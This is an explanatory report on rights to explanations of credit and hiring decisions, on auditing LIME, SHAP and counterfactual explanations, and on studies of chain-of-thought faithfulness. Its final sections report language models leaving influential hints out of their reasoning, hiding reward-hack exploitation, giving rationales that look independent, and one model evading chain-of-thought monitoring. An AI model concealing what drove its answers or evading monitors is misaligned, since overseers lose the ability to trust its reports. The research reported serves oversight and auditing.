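The GDPR's right to an explanation has a large gap because it covers only decisions that a computer makes alone. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap by ruling that a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender draws heavily on it. But if a loan officer genuinely reconsiders each application, the applicant may have no right to an explanation.

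### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills that gap. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system, such as a credit scoring tool, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, even if a human makes the final decision. Anyone who thinks such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

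It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III are postponed to December 2, 2027 for systems like credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right doesn't cover any systems until December 2027.

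### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income clients, notes in a letter to a congressional committee that a lender cannot simply say that an applicant failed to reach its qualifying score.

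The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on these notices. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to repayment. If the invented lender were American and had refused the applicant mainly because of the postcode, its letter about a short credit history would break this rule.

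In other ways the notice gives people less information than the EU court expects. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The lender also has some choice in how it picks the reasons. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

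| | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| Time at address | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in credit history (25 points) when compared with people who just passed, but in income (35 points) when compared with all applicants. Both answers are acceptable. The lender could list all three factors here, but a real model may use dozens, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The choice of method can therefore determine which factors an applicant hears about.

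In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two guidance documents on how these duties apply to AI, which said that a lender could not excuse a vague notice by saying its model was too complicated to understand. The agency withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of others, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center stresses that the withdrawal was not a judgement on their merits and that the duty comes from the Act and its regulation, which still require specific and accurate reasons.

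No similar duty applies when a landlord or bank turns someone away. If the landlord used a report from a credit or tenant-screening agency, the landlord must name the agency and tell the applicant how to get a free copy of the file, but doesn't have to say what in the file caused the refusal. Many courts have also ruled that individuals cannot sue if they don't receive this notice.

### Who checks that a stated reason is true?

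Mostly nobody checks whether a company's explanation is true unless someone complains. In Europe a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from a company, but it first has to decide to investigate. CK at first suspected only that her explanation was inadequate. The contradiction was visible because Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a good score and the phone company had still turned her down. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent a low score and a false account of how it calculated that score, the two would have matched, and the court would have needed something like the expert's list of other scores to discover the problem.

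American regulators can examine a lender's records, and an applicant can sue the lender. Either can obtain the evidence needed to check the lender's reason for a refusal. But an applicant who receives a believable refusal letter has little cause to sue, and a regulator sees only a sample of a lender's refusals.

Language models make this harder, because a lender could easily paste a model's self-explanation into its refusal letter. The EU judgment, Article 86 and the CFPB's commentary don't mention self-explanations. But the EU court requires the principles "actually applied", and the CFPB requires the factors "actually considered or scored", which implies that a self-explanation would have to be faithful.

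It is less clear how a lender would demonstrate this. The CFPB's commentary describes scoring systems, in which the lender can compare points, and decisions by a person, who must have actually reviewed the stated reasons. A language model that reads an application and recommends refusal awards no points to compare, and it is not a person who can testify about what they considered. A cautious lender would test the stated reason by changing the relevant fact in the application and running the model again, though the commentary's wording does not require this.

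### Publishing figures: New York City's Local Law 144

A true reason helps someone contest one decision. If a lender writes to an applicant that she has two years of credit history when she has twelve, she can get the mistake corrected. But she cannot learn from the letter whether the lender refuses applicants of her ethnic group more often, because that pattern exists only across many decisions. New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to make such patterns public in hiring.

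The law bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says it took effect on January 1, 2023, and that enforcement began on July 5.

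*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the auditor has to calculate. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. In both cases the auditor then computes impact ratios. The law sets no pass mark, and the city's guidance says that employers don't have to act on the results (National Law Review, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*).

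Counting who scores above the median can be a poor substitute for measuring whom an employer selects. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of those are men, it selects 14% of men and 6% of women, a ratio of 0.43 that the published audit would not show.

Missing data can also change the result. Suppose an employer selects 200 of 400 men, 180 of 400 women and 40 of 200 people who did not state their sex. Leaving out the last group gives a ratio of 0.9. If everyone in it were a woman, the ratio would be 0.73. That assumption is extreme, but a ratio between the two cannot be ruled out from the published figures. Most of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected reported no results suggesting a breach of the four-fifths rule, but the researchers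 calculated that many of the tools could be in breach once people of unknown race or sex were taken into account. They also criticised audits for combining data in ways readers could not follow. Combined figures can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as they did at pymetrics.

### How many employers complied?

New York City's AI hiring law leaves each employer to judge whether its own tool is covered. The law applies only to a tool that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other factors. An employer that says its recruiters treat a score as one consideration among several can conclude that it does not have to publish anything.

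In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5%. Some of the other employers may have no automated tool, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, so the missing reports don't prove that they broke the law. The low number could also reflect selective publication. An employer that sees a bad impact ratio has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, and 96% of the ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8.

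Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, though the law would not cover all of that software. The city keeps no public collection of the audits. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved a copy could no longer compare the two years.

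The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's summary of the findings, the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department can consult technical experts elsewhere in city government, but it had not asked them about possible violations.

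The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained staff. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department set up a research division in September 2026 with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. A company that breaks Local Law 144 risks a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day. More staff may find more missing audits, but they cannot make an employer fix a tool merely because its published ratio is low, since that requires a law against the disparity itself.

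### Disparate-impact law

American law on disparate impact began with a power company in North Carolina that required a high-school diploma and two test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court held that the requirements were illegal whether or not the company meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the principle into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted it for housing by five votes to four.

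Disparate impact has had a weaker legal basis in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention it, and for decades it applied to lenders through the "effects test" in Regulation B, which implements the Act.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from the rules for organisations that receive federal money, such as universities and hospitals. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from suing under those rules, so federal enforcement had been the main way to apply them.

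The CFPB then rewrote Regulation B, taking the position that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes this as the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has taken that position. The agency received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026.

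Fair housing groups and two firms that test lending models for bias have sued to overturn the rule. They did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the CFPB may well win there, because the Act lacks the wording that such claims usually depend on.

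The executive order did not change employers' liability under the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in 2025, but The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) confirms that this liability extends to automated decisions. Workers who bring these cases are now less likely to get federal help paying for the statistics.

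Some states have done the opposite. New York State added disparate impact to its employment law in December 2025. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that a Connecticut law taking effect on October 1, 2027 will prevent employers from defending themselves by saying that a tool made the decision, and will let the authorities consider whether an employer tested the tool for bias.

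### What a reason or a pattern can prove

Even where disparate impact is illegal, a difference in pass rates does not show which individuals were harmed. If a tool passes 60% of men and 45% of women, it rejects 15 more of every 100 women than it would at the men's rate. The figures don't show which of the 55 rejected women those 15 are. A court can order the employer to change the tool or compensate the group, but a woman who wants to know whether the tool would have passed her if she were a man needs a paired test of her application.

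Under a rule that took effect in July 2026, a disparity in outcomes alone no longer puts an American lender in violation of Regulation B. Statistics on outcomes can still help show that a lender discriminated on purpose, and people can still bring disparate-impact claims against mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer groups had warned in Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) that the rule change would worsen discrimination as lenders adopt AI.

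This makes the truth of the refusal letter more important. American courts have long allowed a jury to infer intentional discrimination when an employer's stated reason is false, and they often apply similar reasoning to lenders. If the applicant could prove that her credit history made no difference and her postcode did, she would have evidence that the notice was inaccurate and some evidence that the lender intended to discriminate.

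## Can an auditor check the explanations a provider supplies?

A lender may be unable to read the reason for a refusal off a complicated model, so it runs a separate tool to produce one. The best-known tools work after the decision and explain one application at a time. To see what they produce, suppose the invented lender's model amounts to this rule:

score = income in £1,000s + 20 for a southern postcode + a further 20 for a southern postcode with at least ten years of credit history

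The lender approves applicants who score 50 or more. The woman it refused earns £35,000, lives in the north and has two years of credit history, so she scores 35. A longer history would leave her score unchanged, while a southern postcode would raise it to 55.

### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals explain one refusal

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour near one application. It makes many altered copies of the application, for example with slightly more income or another postcode, and runs each copy through the model. It gives closer copies more weight, usually exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. It then fits the formula to the model's scores on the weighted copies, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients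 to zero, and presents the largest coefficients as the explanation.

The result depends on σ. If σ is small, copies that differ from the original in two respects count for almost nothing. LIME then gives about 20 points to a southern postcode and none to a long history. If σ is large, all the copies count about equally, including those with both a southern postcode and a long history, and the figures become 30 and 10. (This ignores the penalty and assumes equal numbers of each combination.)

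SHAP takes the gap between the applicant's score and the average score in a reference group, and divides it among the facts on her form. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) uses a rule from game theory to divide the gap. Suppose the reference group is all applicants. They earn £45,000 on average, half of them live in the south, and half of those in each region have long histories. Their average score is 60, which is 25 more than hers.

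SHAP fills in her details one at a time and records how the average changes. Her income lowers it by 10 points whenever it is added. If her postcode is added before her credit history, the postcode lowers the average by 15 and the history doesn't change it. If the history is added first, it lowers the average by 5 and the postcode lowers it by 10. Averaged over every order, her income accounts for −10 points, her postcode for −12.5 and her history for −2.5, which add up to −25. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion subsets of inputs to consider, so in practice software estimates the result. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several ways to estimate it, including a weighted linear regression.

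A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, to help people understand, contest or alter decisions. Here the lender could say that she would have got the loan with a southern postcode, or with £15,000 more income. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender compares differences in income with differences in postcode.

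*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls a counterfactual strong if it is the application closest to the original that gets a different decision. Every closer application therefore gets the same decision as the original. Practical tools usually search nearby and return whatever counterfactual they find, without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

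| | Income | Postcode | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, small σ | 1 point per £1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| LIME, large σ | 1 point per £1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| SHAP, compared with all applicants | −10 | −12.5 | −2.5 |
| SHAP, compared with northern applicants | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | £15,000 more | or a southern one | no change helps |

None of these rows contains a mistake. LIME estimates how the score responds to changes in her application, while SHAP accounts for the difference between her and other people. SHAP compares her with applicants who include southerners with long histories, so it counts her short history against her even though a longer one would not have raised her score. If she is compared only with northern applicants (assuming that they also earn £45,000 on average), her postcode contributes nothing because they all share it.

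The same thing happens with real data. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person's income, and got markedly different accounts of which of the twelve inputs mattered. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, it found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work.

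### How much data does a check need?

An auditor cannot tell which row of the table is the true explanation, but can try to check whether an explanation at least matches what the model does. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this takes when the auditor has only a random sample of applications, with the decision and explanation for each. A campaign group could assemble a similar sample if enough applicants pooled their letters.

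They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant's data and a simple rule that is supposed to hold inside it. For example, the lender might say that it refuses people who earn £30,000 to £40,000 and have less than five years of credit history. The local loss is the share of cases in the region where the rule gets the model's decision wrong:

local loss = P(rule's answer ≠ model's decision, given that the application is in the region)

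In the invented case it is 50%. Half the people in this region live in the south, and the model approves all of them.

To judge a set of explanations, the auditor picks a threshold, such as 10%, and finds the share of applicants whose explanation has a local loss at or above it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this share the explainability loss. They prefer it to an average because an average local loss of 5% could mean that every explanation fails in 5% of its region, or that one in ten fails in half of its region and the others never fail.

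The auditor can only test a rule on applications that fall inside its region. The crucial quantity is therefore the locality, λ, which is the share of all applications that the smallest region contains. The lower bound is that the auditor needs a number of records roughly proportional to

1 / (ελ)

where ε is the error the auditor will tolerate. (The exact power of λ is slightly below one.) With fewer records than this, whatever method the auditor uses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. This is true even if each explanation is as simple as a box inside which everyone supposedly gets the same decision.

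The upper bound comes from a method that works. The auditor splits the records in two and uses the second half to test the explanations in the first. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of records this needs grows as

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where γ is the threshold for an acceptable local loss, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors the auditor tolerates in that threshold and in the final share. Both bounds grow at about the same rate as λ shrinks, so halving the size of the regions roughly doubles the data an auditor needs.

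The regions can be extremely small. Suppose a model uses ten features, each spread evenly over its range and independent of the others, and an explanation applies to a tenth of the range of each. The region then holds

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

of the data, or one ten-billionth. An auditor with a million records would find even one other record in the region for only about one explanation in 10,000, and one record is far too few to estimate how often a rule fails. With two features instead of ten, the same million records would put about 10,000 in each region. Real features are neither independent nor evenly spread, so real regions may hold many more people than this, but lenders also use far more than ten features.

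A provider cannot always solve this by choosing larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple model whose decisions depend on which of three nested spheres a data point lies on. For some points, any explanation that fits a linear rule inside a ball must either be wrong in at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one billionth.

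The theorem does not cover SHAP, because a list of SHAP values specifies neither a region nor a rule that holds within it. Counterfactuals found by searching nearby inputs don't specify a region either. LIME and Anchors fit the definition reasonably well. Anchors reports a box in which nearly everyone gets the same decision, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think its explanations can be checked when the data are a table with few columns.

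The bounds also assume that the auditor cannot choose the inputs. An auditor with black-box access could write about 740 applications that fall inside one region and use them to estimate how often the region's rule fails, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The lender would have to disclose the region, and the applications would have to resemble real ones.

An explanation can pass such a check and still be misleading. If the lender adds "and live in the north" to its rule about incomes and credit histories, the rule becomes correct for everyone in the region and the local loss falls to zero. But the rule still suggests that a short credit history contributed to the refusal, which it did not.

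Günther and colleagues, including Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, later studied when explanations are uninformative, and their analysis does cover SHAP and counterfactuals. They start with all the models that an outsider thinks the provider might be using and that give the applicant's score, then discard those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original, measured by how well its models can fit random labels. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and counterfactuals are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. Both become informative if the outsider knows that the model is simple or stable enough, such as a shallow tree. A provider could therefore make its explanations more useful by also disclosing such a property, but someone would have to verify it.

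### What an auditor can learn from an honest explanation

Explanations can save an auditor a lot of work if the auditor can choose the inputs and trust the answers. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies this case. The auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that at least one pair of inputs differing only in that feature gets different decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random such pairs until one gets different decisions. If 1% of possible pairs would reveal the sensitivity, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

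A single honest counterfactual is enough to reveal the relative weights in a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. The boundary between approval and refusal is flat, so the shortest route to it runs at right angles, in the direction given by the weights. The closest counterfactual therefore changes each feature in proportion to its weight.

Suppose the weights on three features are 3, 0 and 4, and an applicant is 5 points short of approval. The closest application that would succeed changes the features by 0.6, 0 and 0.8, which adds 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 points. From this one query, the auditor learns that the model ignores the second feature for every applicant, because it did not change, and uses the third, because it did. The auditor does not learn the size of the weights.

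This works only if the counterfactual is the closest one and every feature can change, even by a fraction. If the lender mentions only changes that applicants could realistically make, such as earning more, the postcode will never appear, however much it affects the decision. The model must also be linear, and the invented lender's rule is not, because credit history matters only in the south. A counterfactual for the refused applicant would leave out her credit history even though the model uses it for other people.

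Other kinds of explanation helped less in theory, but still helped in practice. In the worst case, an auditor learns no more from an Anchors box than from the decision itself. But with typical boxes on a dataset about income, Yadav and colleagues needed less than half as many queries to learn a linear model to the same accuracy. They also tested decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of questions about the input, and used the path of questions as the explanation. For the deepest tree trained on credit-default data, the auditor needed 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

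Explanations save an auditor less work, or none, if the provider may be lying. An auditor who can trust the decisions but not the explanations would need about 18,000 queries to confirm the stated accuracy of one box to within 1 percentage point, while about 300 random pairs could answer the original question. Checking that no closer counterfactual exists can also be computationally hard. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who is likely to face a dishonest provider to skip Anchors explanations and test the decisions.

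### When the provider and the recipient have opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues argue that people who receive legally required explanations usually cannot count on the provider's honesty. Engineers debugging their own model and scientists looking for patterns in data want the most useful explanation they can get. But a lender explaining a refusal knows the applicant may use the explanation to prove discrimination, so it has a reason to give one that is hard to contest.

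The lender doesn't need to lie to do this. In Bordt and colleagues' view, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an outsider has no standard for calling one reasonable explanation more correct than another. The lender chooses the model, the explanation tool, its settings and often the reference group, and can defend each choice. Researchers have also shown that explanation tools can be made to mislead.

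Bordt and colleagues argue that even an examiner with access to the model gains little from a lender's explanation. To check whether the explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must be able to query the model. An examiner who can query it can test its decisions for discrimination directly, without the explanation.

The claim that no explanation is more correct than another is more convincing for LIME and SHAP than for counterfactuals, because a single query can test a counterfactual. The harder problem is that the lender chooses which change to mention. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that even an auditor who knows the provider's full stated procedure may be unable to tell cherry-picked explanations from honest ones in a limited set of cases.

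Bordt and colleagues do not object to these tools where everyone wants the same thing. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends their use by doctors, but medicine is mostly a setting of that kind, so the paper does not answer the argument about loans. Bordt and colleagues also expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models simple enough for a person to read, though they knew of no research that had tested such models in settings where the parties are hostile to each other.

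Auditors who run the explanation tool themselves avoid the conflict of interest but can still miss unfairness. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) examines partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one input. In the paper's simulated hiring data, the chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell with age for the other. A plot that averages over both genders can hide this. If the two effects were equally strong and the groups equally large, the line would be flat, and age would seem not to matter. Separate plots for each gender would reveal the pattern, but only if the auditor thought to make them.

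### Can better rules make explanations trustworthy?

In a direct reply to Bordt and colleagues, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a cryptographic system called *ExpProof*. The lender first publishes a code that commits it to its model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it supplies a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without disclosing the data. The applicant's computer can then verify that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model. For the neural networks tested, a proof took at most a minute and a half to produce and about an eighth of a second to check.

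This would stop a lender from making decisions with one model and explaining another, or from inventing LIME's results. It cannot show that LIME was the right tool or how large σ should be. Someone, preferably not the lender, would have to fix those choices in advance.

A regulator can also change a lender's incentive to leave factors out of its explanations. If the regulator checks only the factors that appear in refusal letters, a lender can avoid checks on postcodes by never mentioning them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) shows that this incentive disappears if a small share of the checks is independent of what the explanation reports. The five language models tested did not reliably work out the incentive by themselves, but they responded to it once it was spelled out.

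*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) gives the regulator a larger role. In its economic model, a lender wants accurate predictions, while a regulator also wants smaller gaps between groups. The regulator cannot take in a model with hundreds of inputs, so it can either ban such models or set conditions on a simple summary of them. The summary is the linear formula in a few variables that best approximates the lender's scores. The regulator chooses the variables and sets their coefficients, and the lender is free to choose the rest of the model.

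The choice of variables matters greatly. A general-purpose summary uses the variables that best predict repayment, while a targeted one uses those that best predict whether a borrower belongs to a minority, because the regulator and the lender disagree about those variables. Blattner and colleagues compared the two, with five variables in each summary, in a simulation based on about 300,000 credit files with 518 variables. They estimated minority status from names and addresses.

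| | Approval gap in favour of non-minority applicants | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| General-purpose summary | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Targeted summary | about 0 | 0.103 |
| Simple model that the regulator prefers | 1.0 point | 0.114 |

With a targeted summary, the approval gap almost disappeared, and the lender still made better predictions than a five-variable model simple enough to disclose in full. The gap in average predicted repayment shrank from 10.1 to 4.0 percentage points.

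Bordt and colleagues' objection is weaker here because the regulator, not the lender, decides what the explanation covers. The explanation also describes how the model behaves across many applicants, so the lender cannot pick a convenient explanation for each refusal. But the simulated lender never tries to cheat. The regulator also needs the real model's scores for a large sample of people, which a refused applicant will not have.

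A regulator with all those scores could instead measure the approval gap and punish lenders whose gap is too large. Blattner and colleagues reply that a gap that appears after a lender starts using a model may come from a change in who applies, which the lender did not cause. If the regulator punished lenders for the outcome alone, even a lender that shared the regulator's aims might become too cautious and turn away people who would have repaid.

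## Do language models mention what changed their answers?

A lender that assesses applications with a language model can also look for reasons in the model's chain of thought. To test whether the real reasons appear there, researchers add something to the input, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

### How the hint test works

The usual version uses multiple-choice questions. A researcher asks the model a question, records the answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different option. If the answer doesn't move to the hinted option, the researcher drops the case, because the hint had no visible effect to report. If it does move, the researcher reads the chain of thought to see whether it gives the hint as a reason. The result is

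acknowledgement rate = (moved answers whose chain of thought credits the hint) / (all answers that moved to the hinted option)

As an invented example, suppose a model is asked which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars, with the options (A) nitrogen, (B) oxygen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) argon. The model writes that Mars has a thin atmosphere of carbon dioxide and answers C. The researcher then adds a sentence before the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) used this hint, among others. With the hint added, the model answers A.

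The model might write in its new chain of thought that the professor is probably right, which counts as an acknowledgement. It might never mention the professor and write that Mars is a rocky planet like Earth, so its air is probably mostly nitrogen, which counts as an omission. Or it might mention the professor's view, write that it will work the problem out independently, and then give the same argument. Researchers disagree about how to count this case.

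Answers can also change by chance. Suppose that asking a question twice without a hint changes the answer 6% of the time, with the changes spread evenly over the other three options. About 2% of hinted answers would then switch to the hinted option by chance. If 20% switch to it in total, the hint did not cause about a tenth of those switches, and a truthful chain of thought could not attribute them to the hint.

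### From 2023 to the open-weight models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they biased models with suggested answers from a supposed expert, or with example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models followed the bias, but their chains of thought rarely mentioned it. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that its effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

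In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested whether two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, mentioned hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

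Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using the same six kinds of hint. Besides the professor's opinion, these were an earlier answer for the model to stay consistent with, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, details of how a grader would score the reply, and information the model was not supposed to have. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

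How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 35.5% of the consistency hints that changed their answers and 53.9% of the professor's. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model's rate on one kind of hint therefore does not reliably predict its rate on another. None of these studies tested a postcode in a loan application.

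### What reaches the final answer

Most users read only the final answer, which often omits what the chain of thought contains. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models gave the hinted answer instead of the correct one.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
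| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the hinted answer 819 times without using any of these words in its final answers, although they appeared in 93% of its chains of thought. For Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared in the chain of thought but not the final answer in only 19.6% of cases.

Young's word search is imprecise because its list includes "consistent", "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a science answer that has nothing to do with a hint, and because it misses paraphrases. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but a loan officer who sees only the model's recommendation is likely to miss a good deal that the chain of thought would have revealed.

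### Cues that the user did not type

A model that assesses loans might look up the applicant's file with a software tool, so whatever influences it arrives in the tool's output rather than the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics or other leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

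Gema and colleagues counted a chain of thought as disclosing the influence of the user's views only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, because merely mentioning those views does not show that they affected the answer. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence of the user's preference came through a tool rather than a user message, and also less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop from user messages to tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them state the decision more often.

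The study provides weaker evidence than an ordinary hint test that the cue caused the answer. Answers matched the user's leaning between 43% and 58% of the time, and a model that took a side at random would match about half the time. The team reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but some of what looks like unreported influence may still be coincidence.

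### The leading models of late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hint-style tests on Astra, which the company released in September. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads Astra's chain of thought and judges whether a planted change influenced the answer. The score combines how often Sol detects real influence with how often it correctly finds none, so reporting influence every time earns no credit.

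Averaged over these and other tests, the reader could infer less from Astra's chains of thought than from those of the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when the chains of thought were longer, except on one set of health questions. On those questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than the earlier model's did. Young found the reverse in the open-weight models, so an auditor should read both the chain of thought and the final answer.

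*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the three leading American developers publish. Anthropic scores unfaithful reasoning in its system cards and consistently finds some, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover faithfulness systematically, but the company says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models. The companies use different tests, so their results do not show whose model is most faithful. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

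### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

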